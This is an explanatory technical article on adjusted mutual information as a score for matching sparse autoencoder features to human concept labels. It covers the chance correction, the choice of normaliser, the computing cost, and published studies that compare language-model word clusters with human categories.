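# Adjusted Mutual Information as a Score for Matching Sparse Autoencoder Features to Human Concept Labels

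## Sparse features, concept labels and agreement by chance

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how closely two groupings of the same items agree, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It comes from cluster analysis, where researchers use it to compare the groups an algorithm finds with a reference grouping. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally have since used it to check whether the features of a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into parts, match concepts that people have labelled.

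### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents every token by a vector of numbers, called activations. The individual entries of this vector, called neurons, tend to be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction in the activation space and the directions overlap.

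A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this packing. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and produces a much longer vector $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of $x$ from the few entries that are left:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

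Training adjusts the $W$ matrices and $b$ vectors. The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros, and designs differ mainly in how it does so. Some set negative values to zero, some keep only the $K$ largest values, and some apply a separate learned threshold to each entry. In the basic design, the training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. A heavier penalty leaves fewer entries active. It can also reduce reconstruction quality, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*.

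Each of the $M$ entries is a feature, often called a latent, and the set of features is the dictionary. An item is a unit that people label and the autoencoder runs on, such as a token, a word, an image or a document. A feature fires on an item when its entry is above zero, and its firing rate is the share of items on which it fires.

Dictionary sizes range from thousands of features to tens of millions. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) uses autoencoders with at most 4,096 features, trained on image models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) provides dictionaries of up to about a million features for Google's Gemma 3 language models, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses up to 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The number of features active at once grows far more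 slowly than the dictionary, so the average firing rate, which is the number active divided by the dictionary size, falls sharply as dictionaries get larger.

| Work | Items | Features in the dictionary | Active per item | Average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and colleagues | images | 128 to 4,096 | 32 in most designs | 25% down to 0.8% |
| McDougall and colleagues | tokens | about 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | 0.9% down to 0.001% |
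| Templeton and colleagues | tokens | about 1 million to 34 million | under 300 | under 0.03% down to under 0.001% |

Individual features vary widely around these averages. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on abbreviations of a single journal's name, about 0.02% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens and concluded that many of them carry real information, some of it about parts of speech. McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty aimed at such features and eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, roughly 65% of features did not fire at all over a sample of ten million tokens.

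### Where the labels come from

The training loss has no term for human concepts, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with features that mean nothing to a person. Klotz and colleagues therefore argue that researchers have to measure the match with human concepts directly and cannot infer it from the architecture or the reconstruction error. They use existing human annotations as a scalable substitute for asking people about each feature. McDougall and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality. Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure based on total information but gave up on it because it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed.

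A concept label records whether an item shows a given concept, or which category it belongs to. For images, Klotz and colleagues used bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes (colours, shapes and patterns of body parts) and everyday scenes with labelled objects. For words, the usual labels are grammatical categories such as noun or verb. Some labels can be derived from the text by a fixed rule. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) scored features against the first letter of a token, and Bricken and colleagues used Unicode character ranges to identify Arabic script. Whole documents may have topic labels.

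For abstract concepts, Templeton and colleagues thought it difficult to measure rigorously whether the concept is present in a text, so they had a language model rate examples against a rubric instead. Scores against human labels therefore tend to cover concepts that someone already had a reason to annotate, and a feature that scores low on all of them may still track something real.

### From a feature and a label to a table

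A feature outputs a number, while a concept label is yes or no, so the usual first step is to binarise the feature. Klotz and colleagues set it to 1 wherever the activation is above zero and to 0 elsewhere. This discards how strongly the feature fired, which can matter. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of Bricken and colleagues, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script feature fires. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. A higher cut-off would give a smaller, purer set of firings, and so a different score for the same feature. Klotz and colleagues defend the cut-off at zero by arguing that a feature whose strength encodes several distinct concepts has not separated them and deserves a lower score.

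After binarisation, four counts describe the whole relation between one feature and one label. Take eight words, four of them nouns, and a feature that fires on three of the nouns and on one other word:

| | Noun | Not a noun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature silent | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

This is a contingency table. Its rows divide the eight words into two groups, and its columns divide them into two other groups. Each division is a partition, meaning that every item belongs to exactly one group. Clustering scores compare partitions. A label with more categories gives a partition with more groups, such as 26 for first letters. The dictionary as a whole is not a partition, because dozens of features can fire on the same item.

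### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain the group of a randomly chosen item is. For a partition $U$ of $N$ items into groups of sizes $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, it is

$$H(U) = -\sum_i \frac{a_i}{N} \ln \frac{a_i}{N}$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A partition into two groups of four has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for two groups. Lopsided partitions have much less. A label that applies to 0.13% of tokens, like Arabic script above, has an entropy of about 0.01 nats, and a feature that never fires has an entropy of zero.

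Mutual information (MI) is the amount by which knowing an item's group in one partition reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other. Write $n_{ij}$ for the count in row $i$ and column $j$ of the table, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the row and column totals. Then

$$I(U,V) = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N} \ln \frac{N\,n_{ij}}{a_i\,b_j}$$

where empty cells contribute nothing. The fraction inside the logarithm compares the actual count with $a_i b_j / N$, the count that a table with no association would have. In the example that count is 2 for every cell. The two cells holding 3 contribute $\frac{3}{8}\ln 1.5$ each and the two holding 1 contribute $\frac{1}{8}\ln 0.5$ each, so the MI comes to 0.131 nats out of a possible 0.693. MI is zero when every cell equals its no-association count, and it can never exceed the smaller of the two entropies.

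MI also stays the same if the words a feature fires on are swapped with the words it doesn't fire on. A feature that fired on one noun and three other words would score the same 0.131 nats, although nobody would call it a noun feature. A researcher therefore has to check the direction of the match separately.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting and feature absorption affect these tables even when a sparse autoencoder feature clearly tracks a concept. In feature splitting, a concept that one feature covers in a small dictionary is spread over several narrower features in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some items that show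 its concept, because a more specific feature fires there and represents the general concept as well as its own. Chanin and colleagues' main example is a "starts with S" feature that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own feature.

Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty, which is lower for one active feature than for two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in a toy setting where they knew the true concepts. One concept was present 25% of the time and a second 5% of the time, always together with the first. The autoencoder's feature for the first concept did not fire when the second was present, so it fired 20% of the time instead of 25%. It never fired when the first concept was absent. With these rates, the formula above gives an MI of 0.375 nats against a label entropy of 0.562, so missing a fifth of the positive items leaves the MI a third below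 its maximum.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not remove it. Newer training methods help somewhat. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries are nested, so the first part of each must also work as a smaller dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that this design reduces absorption by encouraging broad features to form early in the dictionary. The paper also notes that wider dictionaries still use their extra capacity for more specific concepts. A low MI can therefore mean that the feature is unrelated to the concept or that the dictionary and the labels differ in granularity.

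### Why unrelated groupings still agree

The opposite error is a score that is too high. Suppose the feature in the eight-word example has no connection with nouns and fires on four words at random. There are 70 ways to choose the four. In 36 of them exactly two are nouns, so every cell of the table holds 2 and the MI is zero. In 32 the split is three to one in either direction, and the MI is 0.131 nats. In the remaining two the feature fires on all the nouns or none, and the MI reaches its maximum of 0.693. The average over all 70 is 0.080 nats. Because MI can't go below zero, chance deviations in either direction raise the average instead of cancelling out. A random feature scores at least 0.131 in 34 of the 70 cases, so the observed 0.131 is weaker evidence of a noun feature than it looked.

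This effect shrinks with more items and grows with more groups, because extra groups spread the same items over more cells and make each count noisier. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, showed the effect of adding groups. They fixed a "true" clustering of a set of points, then generated 10,000 random clusterings for each number of groups $K$, putting every point into one of the $K$ groups with equal probability. They compared each random clustering with the true one using normalised MI, here MI divided by the geometric mean of the two entropies. The settings ranged from 30 points with 5 true groups to 2,000 points with 25.

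The average normalised MI rose steadily as $K$ grew, most steeply where there were few points per group. The random clusterings were all unrelated to the true clustering, so a fair score would have stayed flat. With normalised MI, a random clustering with seven groups is more likely than not to score higher than one with three, purely because it has more groups.

Their remedy was AMI, which subtracts the average MI of random groupings with the same group sizes and rescales the result so that a perfect match still scores 1. When they repeated the experiment with AMI, the averages were within a few thousandths of zero at 30 points and even closer in the larger settings. This is good evidence that the correction removes the bias it was designed for. The derivation assumes fixed group sizes, but the averages were near zero even though the group sizes in the random clusterings varied.

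It's much less clear whether subtracting the average chance agreement gives a trustworthy score for sparse autoencoder features. In 2009, Vinh and colleagues used random groups of roughly equal size, whereas a binarised feature may put one token in five thousand into one group and the rest into the other. They assigned each point independently, but neighbouring tokens come from the same sentence and share much of their context. They also reported averages over thousands of random clusterings, while a researcher looking for a noun feature searches thousands of candidates, many of which fire on overlapping sets of items, and reports the best.

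## How adjusted mutual information is calculated

Adjusted mutual information subtracts the average MI of unrelated groupings, so its value depends on how "unrelated" is defined. Vinh and colleagues used the permutation model, which keeps each group's size fixed and assigns items to groups at random. The adjusted Rand index, an older score based on pairs of items, uses the same model. Under this model, the expected MI can be calculated exactly by counting, without simulation.

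As a small example, suppose a feature fires on three of ten items and a concept label applies to three of the ten. The overlap is the number of items on which the feature fires and the label applies, and it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Because the group sizes stay fixed, the overlap determines the rest of the contingency table. With an overlap of $n$, there are $3-n$ items where only the feature fires, $3-n$ where only the label applies, and $4+n$ with neither.

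### Counting the assignments

Suppose the partition $U$ has $R$ groups of sizes $a_1, \ldots, a_R$, and the partition $V$ has $C$ groups of sizes $b_1, \ldots, b_C$. The $N$ items can fill the groups of $U$ in

$$\frac{N!}{a_1!\,a_2!\cdots a_R!}$$

different ways. There are $N!$ orders in which to deal out the items, and the division removes reorderings inside a group, which make no difference. For the feature in the example this gives $10!/(3!\,7!) = 120$. The label also has 120 possible assignments, and any of them can go with any of the feature's, so there are $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ joint assignments.

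Many joint assignments produce the same contingency table. The number that produce a particular table with cells $n_{ij}$ is $N!$ divided by the product of all the $n_{ij}!$. An overlap of 1 means cells of 1, 2, 2 and 5, which 7,560 joint assignments produce. Dividing by the total number of joint assignments gives the probability of a table $M$:

$$P(M) = \frac{\prod_i a_i!\,\prod_j b_j!}{N!\,\prod_{i,j} n_{ij}!}$$

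For an overlap of 1 this is 7,560 / 14,400, or 0.525.

It is enough to shuffle one of the two partitions. Lazarenko and Bonald (2021) prove in *Pairwise Adjusted Mutual Information* that the average MI is the same whichever one is shuffled. We can therefore keep the labels fixed and place the feature's three firings at random among the ten items. Of the 120 possible placements, 63 give an overlap of 1, so the probability is again 0.525.

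### Averaging one cell at a time

The expected MI can be calculated directly by listing every possible table, multiplying each table's MI by its probability and adding the results. This is easy when there are only four possible tables, but infeasible when the tables are large. Romano, Bailey and colleagues (2014) point out in *Standardized Mutual Information for Clustering Comparisons* that even counting the tables with given row and column totals is #P-complete. This means it is among the hardest counting problems and has no known efficient method.

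Vinh and colleagues avoided listing every possible contingency table by changing the order of summation. MI is a sum over the table's cells, so its average is the sum of each cell's average contribution. They therefore only needed to know how often each cell takes each value, regardless of the other cells.

The count in one cell behaves like a draw from an urn. Put $N$ marbles in the urn, colour $b_j$ of them red, and draw $a_i$ without putting any back. The number of red marbles in the draw follows the hypergeometric distribution:

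$$P(n_{ij} = n) = \binom{b_j}{n} \times \binom{N-b_j}{a_i-n} \Big/ \binom{N}{a_i}$$

The first binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the $n$ red marbles, the second counts the ways to fill the rest of the draw with other marbles, and the denominator counts all possible draws. In the example, red marbles are items with the label and the draw is the set of items on which the feature fires. The count $n$ can't exceed the smaller of $a_i$ and $b_j$. It also can't fall below $a_i + b_j - N$ when that number is positive, because two groups whose sizes add up to more than $N$ must share at least that many items.

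With the binomial coefficients written out as factorials, the expected MI is

$$E[I] = \sum_{i=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\sum_{n} \frac{n}{N}\,\ln\frac{N n}{a_i b_j}\cdot\frac{a_i!\,b_j!\,(N-a_i)!\,(N-b_j)!}{N!\,n!\,(a_i-n)!\,(b_j-n)!\,(N-a_i-b_j+n)!}$$

The outer sums run over the cells of the table, and the inner sum runs over the counts that a cell can hold. The factor $n/N$ and the logarithm together are the cell's contribution to ordinary MI. The fraction of factorials is the urn probability. Apart from $N!$, its denominator holds one factorial for each kind of item: those in both groups, those in only one of the two, and those in neither. A count of zero contributes nothing. (The 2009 paper gives the convention as $0 \log 0 = 1$, a misprint for 0 that matters to anyone who codes the formula from the page.)

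In the ten-item case, the cell where the feature fires and the label applies contributes 0.0365 nats to the expected MI. Each of the two mismatched cells contributes 0.0131, and the cell with neither contributes 0.0050. The total is 0.0677 nats. The calculation doesn't use the observed overlap, so every feature that fires on exactly three of these items has the same expected MI with this label.

### The adjusted score

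To turn the expected value into a score, Vinh and colleagues used a general recipe for correcting an index for chance. It subtracts the expected value from the index, then divides by the gap between the maximum and the expected value:

$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U,V) - E[I]}{B(U,V) - E[I]}$$

Here $B$ is the normaliser, an upper bound on MI calculated from the two entropies. In the example, both partitions have an entropy of 0.6109 nats, so every normaliser in use equals that value, and the denominator is $0.6109 - 0.0677 = 0.5432$.

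| Overlap | Shuffles out of 120 | MI (nats) | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.1328 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 63 | 0.0011 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.1328 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6109 | 1 |

AMI is negative at an overlap of 1. With no association the overlap would average 0.9, so a table with an overlap of 1 has almost no MI, less than the average across shuffles. A negative AMI therefore indicates unusually little dependence between feature and label, not that the feature avoids the concept. The feature that does avoid the concept, with an overlap of 0, has a positive AMI.

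### Blindness to direction

Like MI, AMI does not show whether a feature's association with a label is positive or negative, so overlaps of 0 and 2 have the same AMI in the table. Even a feature that fires on exactly the seven items without the label has an AMI of 1.

Adjusted mutual information was developed to compare clusterings. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the score should stay the same when someone renames the groups. The documentation for *adjusted_mutual_info_score* in the Python library scikit-learn includes an example in which the two groups have swapped names and the score is still 1.0. Swapping the groups does matter for a sparse autoencoder feature, because firing and not firing mean different things.

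Accepting only features whose overlap with the concept exceeds $a_i b_j / N$, the value expected under no association, excludes features that score highly by avoiding the concept. This check matters more for features that fire on a large share of items and for common labels such as "noun", because a rare feature can hardly earn a high score by avoiding a rare concept. If each covers 1% of a large sample and they never coincide, the MI is about 0.0001 nats and the entropy is 0.056 nats, so the AMI is roughly 0.002.

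### Four normalisers

MI can't exceed the smaller of the two entropies, so the minimum, geometric mean, arithmetic mean and maximum of the entropies are all valid upper bounds. They increase in that order unless the entropies are equal. Using a larger bound as the normaliser moves AMI closer to zero, whether it is positive or negative.

The choice matters when the groups differ in size. If the label stays on three of ten items but the feature fires on only one item, which has the label, the MI is 0.134 nats and the expected MI is 0.067. The entropy is 0.325 for the feature and 0.611 for the label.

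| Normaliser | Upper bound (nats) | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.325 | 0.26 |
| Geometric mean | 0.446 | 0.18 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.468 | 0.17 |
| Maximum | 0.611 | 0.12 |

The same table of counts gives scores that differ by a factor of two. No feature that fires only once could score higher against this label, so none of the four bounds can be reached here. The bounds are derived from the entropies and don't account for which tables the group sizes allow.

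Normalising by the minimum also gives an AMI of 1 whenever one partition fully determines the other, even if the two differ. For example, a label might sort words by first letter into 26 groups, while a feature fires on exactly the words beginning with S. The label determines whether the feature fires, so the MI equals the feature's entropy and the minimum-normalised score is 1. The other three normalisers give less than 1, because the feature doesn't separate the remaining 25 letters. A researcher who only wants an S feature may prefer the minimum, though comparing the feature with a yes-or-no label for S would be more direct.

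In 2009 Vinh and colleagues used the geometric mean in their main definition and listed the arithmetic mean and the maximum as alternatives. scikit-learn offers these three and the minimum. Its default changed from the maximum to the arithmetic mean in version 0.22, so the same code can return different scores on the same data depending on the version. According to scikit-learn's user guide, "no firm rules exist" for choosing among them, and practice varies by field. Published AMI scores are hard to compare unless each study names its normaliser.

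One formal argument for normalising by the arithmetic mean is that it makes the AMI identical to the chance-corrected variation of information, as Vinh and colleagues showed. The variation of information, $H(U) + H(V) - 2I(U,V)$, is a distance between partitions that measures the uncertainty that remains about each once the other is known.

*Normalized mutual information is a biased measure* (2023) argues that all symmetric normalisers, which treat the two partitions alike, make the score depend spuriously on the output of the algorithm being evaluated. In its tests on algorithms that find communities in networks, the choice of measure significantly affected which algorithm ranked best. The paper is about normalised MI, but AMI also has a symmetric denominator with any of the four normalisers, and an autoencoder feature takes the place of the algorithm's output. When a researcher compares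 many features with one label, a symmetric normaliser generally gives each feature a different upper bound. Dividing by the label's entropy alone would keep that bound constant.

### One minus AMI is not a metric

One minus AMI can be used when a distance is needed instead of a similarity, but it isn't a metric. Vinh and colleagues proved this for the adjusted measures in their longer 2010 paper. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third point.

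With the default normaliser, eight items are enough to show that the distance 1 − AMI can violate the triangle inequality. Let partition $A$ separate items 1–4 from 5–8, and let partition $C$ separate items 1, 2, 5 and 6 from the rest. They share no information, so their AMI is −0.13 and their distance is 1.13. Let $B$ split the items into the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Its AMI with both $A$ and $C$ is 0.53. The distances from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$ add up to only 0.93, which is less than the distance from $A$ to $C$.

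The 2010 paper recommends the normalised information distance as a general-purpose measure. This distance is one minus the ratio of MI to the larger entropy. It is a metric, but correcting it for chance removes that property. The loss matters little for ranking features against a label, but more for clustering the features themselves or for fast nearest-neighbour search, since efficient methods often rely on the triangle inequality to skip comparisons.

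### How large the correction is

The 2010 paper also contains upper bounds on the expected MI, which make it possible to judge the size of the correction without evaluating the full sum. Multiplying each urn probability by its count $n$ gives, up to a constant, the probabilities of a slightly smaller urn with $N-1$ marbles, $b_j-1$ of them red, and $a_i-1$ draws. This turns the expected MI into a weighted average of logarithms, with weights $a_i b_j/N^2$ that sum to 1. The logarithm curves downwards, so taking the average inside it can only increase the result. Doing this separately for each cell gives

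$$E[I] \le \sum_{i,j} \frac{a_i b_j}{N^2}\,\ln\left[\frac{N}{a_i b_j}\left(1 + \frac{(a_i-1)(b_j-1)}{N-1}\right)\right]$$

and doing it once more across the cells removes the group sizes altogether:

$$E[I] \le \ln\frac{N + RC - R - C}{N-1} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{(R-1)(C-1)}{N-1}\right)$$

For the ten-item example, these bounds are 0.097 and 0.105 nats, and the exact value is 0.068 nats. For fixed numbers of groups, the simpler bound goes to zero as the number of items grows, so AMI approaches ordinary normalised MI.

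The correction is substantial when there are many groups and few items. In an example with 100 items, Vinh and colleagues report that chance alone gives an expected MI of 0.4618 nats, about a fifth of the maximum of nearly 2.3. Ten equal groups on each side give a similar figure of 0.497 for 100 items. With 1,000 items, the expected MI for these groups falls to about 0.041, or 2% of the maximum. This fits their rule of thumb that the correction matters little once there are around 100 items per group.

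A single binarised feature and a yes-or-no label have only two groups each, so the simpler bound becomes $\ln\frac{N}{N-1}$, or roughly $1/N$. On a million tokens, the expected MI is therefore at most about a millionth of a nat. Even the rare Arabic-script label has an entropy of about 0.01 nats, which is ten thousand times larger. AMI and normalised MI are therefore nearly equal for such a pair.

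In the ten-item example with an overlap of 2, normalised MI is 0.217 and AMI is 0.12. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, both are 0.217. The correction therefore matters most in small samples, for partitions with many groups, and for features or labels so rare that their own entropy is close to the expected MI. It changes the score very little in a typical comparison of one feature with one label over a large body of text.

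### What a mean of zero guarantees

Under the permutation model, the average AMI over all shuffles is exactly zero, whichever normaliser the researcher picks. This is because shuffling does not change the group sizes, so the two entropies and the expected MI are the same in every shuffle, and the denominator of AMI is constant. In the ten-item table, 56 shuffles have an AMI of 0.120, 63 have −0.1225 and one has 1, and the 120 values add up to zero, apart from rounding.

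AMI averages zero over random shuffles, but the scores of individual shuffles vary around that mean. In the ten-item case, their standard deviation is 0.15. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, it is about 0.001. An AMI of 0.12 could therefore easily arise by chance in the small sample, but it is overwhelming evidence of association in the large one.

AMI is also not a significance test. In the ten-item case, a random feature scores 0.12 or more in 57 of the 120 shuffles, nearly half. In 22 of the 120 (18%), the association is also in the right direction, with an overlap of at least 2. The urn formula gives these probabilities directly for a two-by-two table. For larger tables, Romano and colleagues note that an exact p-value for MI is as hard to compute as Fisher's exact test, which researchers who compare clusterings avoid because it takes so much computation.

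The 2009 paper proposed a test based on the variance of MI instead, but its method for computing that variance is wrong. It squares each cell's term in the formula for the expected MI and leaves out the products of terms from different cells. Those products matter because the cells constrain one another. If the feature fires on more of the labelled items, fewer labelled items are left among those it doesn't fire on. In the ten-item case, the 2009 method gives a variance of 0.0148, while the true value is 0.0068. Romano and colleagues derived the full expression for the variance, and dividing the excess MI by the resulting standard deviation gives a standardised score.

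The guarantee that unrelated features score zero on average also holds only under the permutation model, which treats all shuffles as equally likely, including those that scatter a sentence's tokens across the whole sample. If real but irrelevant structure links neighbouring tokens, the average score of unrelated features can differ from zero. Vinh and colleagues acknowledged earlier criticism that the permutation model is artificial. They answered that the expected value under this model is still more informative in practice than a theoretical bound, because researchers can use it to see how an average bad clustering would score.

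Their simulations only partly support this answer. Klede, Schwinn and colleagues (2023) observe in *FastAMI* that assigning items to all groups with equal probability overemphasises groups of similar size. It can also produce fewer groups than intended. With 100 items and 30 groups, at least one group stays empty about two-thirds of the time. The simulations therefore departed only mildly from the permutation model.

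### Features that never fire

The formula can be undefined when a partition has a single group, as it does for a feature that never fires in the sample. Its entropy, MI and expected MI are all zero, so with some normalisers the score is zero divided by zero. scikit-learn handles these cases separately in `_supervised.py`, the source file that contains its AMI function. The function returns 0 if only one partition has a single group. If both do, it treats them as a perfect match and returns 1.

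The rule that two single groups get a perfect score is reasonable for clusterings, where two algorithms may both put all items in one group, but it can cause a serious error for autoencoder features. If a concept doesn't occur in the sample, its label has a single group, and so does every silent feature, which therefore gets a perfect score for that concept. Silent features can make up most of a large dictionary, as they did in the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained. A researcher who scores a large dictionary against many labels should remove silent features and absent concepts before taking any maximum or average.

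### Computing cost

Ordinary MI is a sum with one term per cell of the contingency table. Expected MI also sums over the possible counts in each cell, and the total work grows with the number of items multiplied by the number of groups in whichever grouping has more. According to scikit-learn's documentation, AMI takes roughly ten times as long to compute as scores such as the adjusted Rand index. Klede and colleagues write that many researchers use normalised MI for large datasets because it is faster, even though it lacks the correction for chance.

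Expected mutual information takes relatively little computation for a single feature. The table has only four cells, and the number of possible counts in each is at most one more than the size of the smallest group. A feature that fires on 200 tokens needs about 200 terms per cell, even in a sample of a million. The expected value depends only on the sample size, the number of firings and the size of the label, so features that fire equally often can share it for the same label. The largest combination in the work of Klotz and colleagues, 4,096 features and 312 attributes, makes about 1.3 million pairs, but far fewer distinct expected values if many features fire equally often.

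Computing time becomes an obstacle for partitions with many groups, such as one that groups tokens by their most active feature. In an experiment with 5,000 items, Klede and colleagues increased the number of groups in both partitions from 500 to 4,500, and the exact calculation took nearly 100 times as long.

Lazarenko and Bonald proposed a correction that is faster to compute, the pairwise AMI. It averages only over shuffles in which two randomly chosen items exchange labels. This average has an explicit formula, and given the table, its computing time doesn't depend on the number of items. They applied ten clustering algorithms to each of 79 datasets and ranked the results by agreement with the reference labels. On 65 of the datasets, the rank correlation between the pairwise and standard corrections exceeded 0.95. On the largest datasets, the pairwise calculation was about ten times faster.

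This shortcut is flawed because a single exchange leaves most of the original agreement in place. In the ten-item example with an overlap of 2, about three-quarters of the exchanges don't change the table. The pairwise average is 0.111 nats, compared with 0.068 for the full average, so the normalised score drops from 0.12 to 0.04. The pairwise average also depends on the observed table, not just the group sizes, so overlaps of 0 and 2 no longer tie. The feature with an overlap of 0 scores slightly higher, at 0.047 against 0.044.

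Klede and colleagues found the same underestimate on a larger scale. Over about 66,000 comparisons from the same collection of datasets, the rank correlation of the pairwise score with exact AMI was only 0.577. They normalised the pairwise score, while Lazarenko and Bonald didn't and ranked clusterings within each dataset, which may explain part of the difference. Pairwise values aren't comparable with published AMI scores, whether or not they are normalised.

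FastAMI keeps the full permutation model and estimates the expected MI by random sampling. Each step draws a group size from each partition and then an overlap from the hypergeometric distribution, adjusted to exclude overlaps of zero because they add nothing to the MI. Sampling stops when the estimated error reaches a chosen precision. The method also avoids storing the contingency table, which can take up a lot of memory.

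FastAMI was much faster than scikit-learn on large networks. Klede and colleagues made 15 pairwise comparisons among six groupings of each network, and allowed each comparison up to 2,000 seconds and 504 gigabytes of memory. On a network of about 320,000 nodes, scikit-learn completed 13 of the 15 comparisons and took more than two hours in total. FastAMI completed all 15 in 4.5 seconds, with an average error of about 0.003, compared with about 0.31 for the pairwise score. FastAMI also completed every comparison on a network of 66 million nodes, where scikit-learn completed none.

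FastAMI is poorly suited to single features, however. Its stopping rule uses relative error when the expected MI is at least 1 nat and absolute error when it is lower. At the precision of 0.01 that Klede and colleagues used, the tolerated error is as large as the entropy of the Arabic-script label. The exact formula is better for single features, and it takes little compute because the table has only four cells.

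## Studies that used the score on language-model features

A yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no concept label each form a partition, so a researcher can calculate their AMI directly. Published work on language models has instead used AMI to compare clusterings. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) grouped words by their vectors in a language model and compared the groups with human categories. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak) repeated the comparison but grouped words by the sparse autoencoder features they activate. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped the features themselves in two ways and compared the two groupings.

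| Study | Items | First partition | Second partition | What an AMI of 0 would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues | words | clusters of similar word vectors | human categories | The clusters carry as much information about the categories as random groups of the same sizes do on average |
| Bolik and colleagues | words | clusters of words with similar sets of active features | human categories | The same, for clusters built from feature sets |
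| Li and colleagues | features | clusters of features that fire in the same passages | clusters of features with similar decoder directions | Knowing which features fire together helps no more in predicting their directions than a random grouping does on average |

### Word vectors and human categories

Shani and colleagues took their categories from three psychology studies in which people judged how well items fit categories such as furniture, birds or clothing. Eleanor Rosch's 1973 study has 48 items in 8 categories and her 1975 study has 552 items in 10. A 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg has 449 items in 18. These counts add up to 1,049 items and 36 categories, although Shani and colleagues report 34 categories.

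The 2026 version of the paper covers more than 40 models, including the BERT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and the older word-vector methods Word2Vec and GloVe. The basic comparison uses static embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before processing them. The researchers clustered these with k-means, which assigns each word to the nearest of $K$ cluster centres, moves each centre to the mean of its words, and repeats. They set $K$ to the number of human categories in each dataset and averaged the results over 100 random starts. They also took vectors from the later layers, placing each word after "This is a" to give every word the same neutral context.

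Correcting for chance matters a lot with samples this small. If all groups were equal in size, the expected MI of unrelated groupings would be about 30% of its maximum for the 1973 data, 13% for the 1978 data and 3% for the 1975 data. Averaging uncorrected scores over the three datasets would mix very different levels of chance agreement.

In the main text of the 2026 version, AMI averaged about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a fairly small model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as the best layers of modern language models. Larger models had no systematic advantage in English, but they did when the researchers translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

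The detailed results for static embeddings in the paper's appendix are much lower. These are the figures for BERT-large and for Gemma 2 9B, a larger and more recent model:

| Dataset | BERT-large: normalised MI | AMI | Adjusted Rand index | Gemma 2 9B: normalised MI | AMI | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosch 1973 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.113 | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.061 |
| Rosch 1975 | 0.165 | 0.273 | 0.222 | 0.078 | 0.161 | 0.096 |
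| McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 | 0.120 | 0.159 | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.140 | 0.064 |

The highest AMI in the appendix table is 0.29, so these models cannot average 0.45. A few values are slightly negative, such as −0.02 for Qwen2.5 0.5B on the 1975 data.

The normalised MI values are also puzzling, and evidently aren't ordinary normalised MI. Some are negative, down to −0.07, but MI is never below zero. In most rows AMI is higher than normalised MI, which is impossible if both use the same normaliser, because subtracting the same chance value from the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 can only make it smaller. The researchers compared their clusters with random clusterings, and subtracting a random baseline would produce some negative values. It wouldn't fully explain the −0.07, though, because that value is for the 1975 data, where chance contributes only about 0.03.

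It's therefore safer to rely on the paper's comparisons than on its absolute scores. One comparison follows OLMo-7B through 57 training checkpoints. Its AMI with the human categories rose quickly at first and then slowly, while the layer with the highest AMI moved from layer 28 towards the middle of the network. The datasets and method were the same at every checkpoint, so an error in the overall level of the scores would matter less to this comparison.

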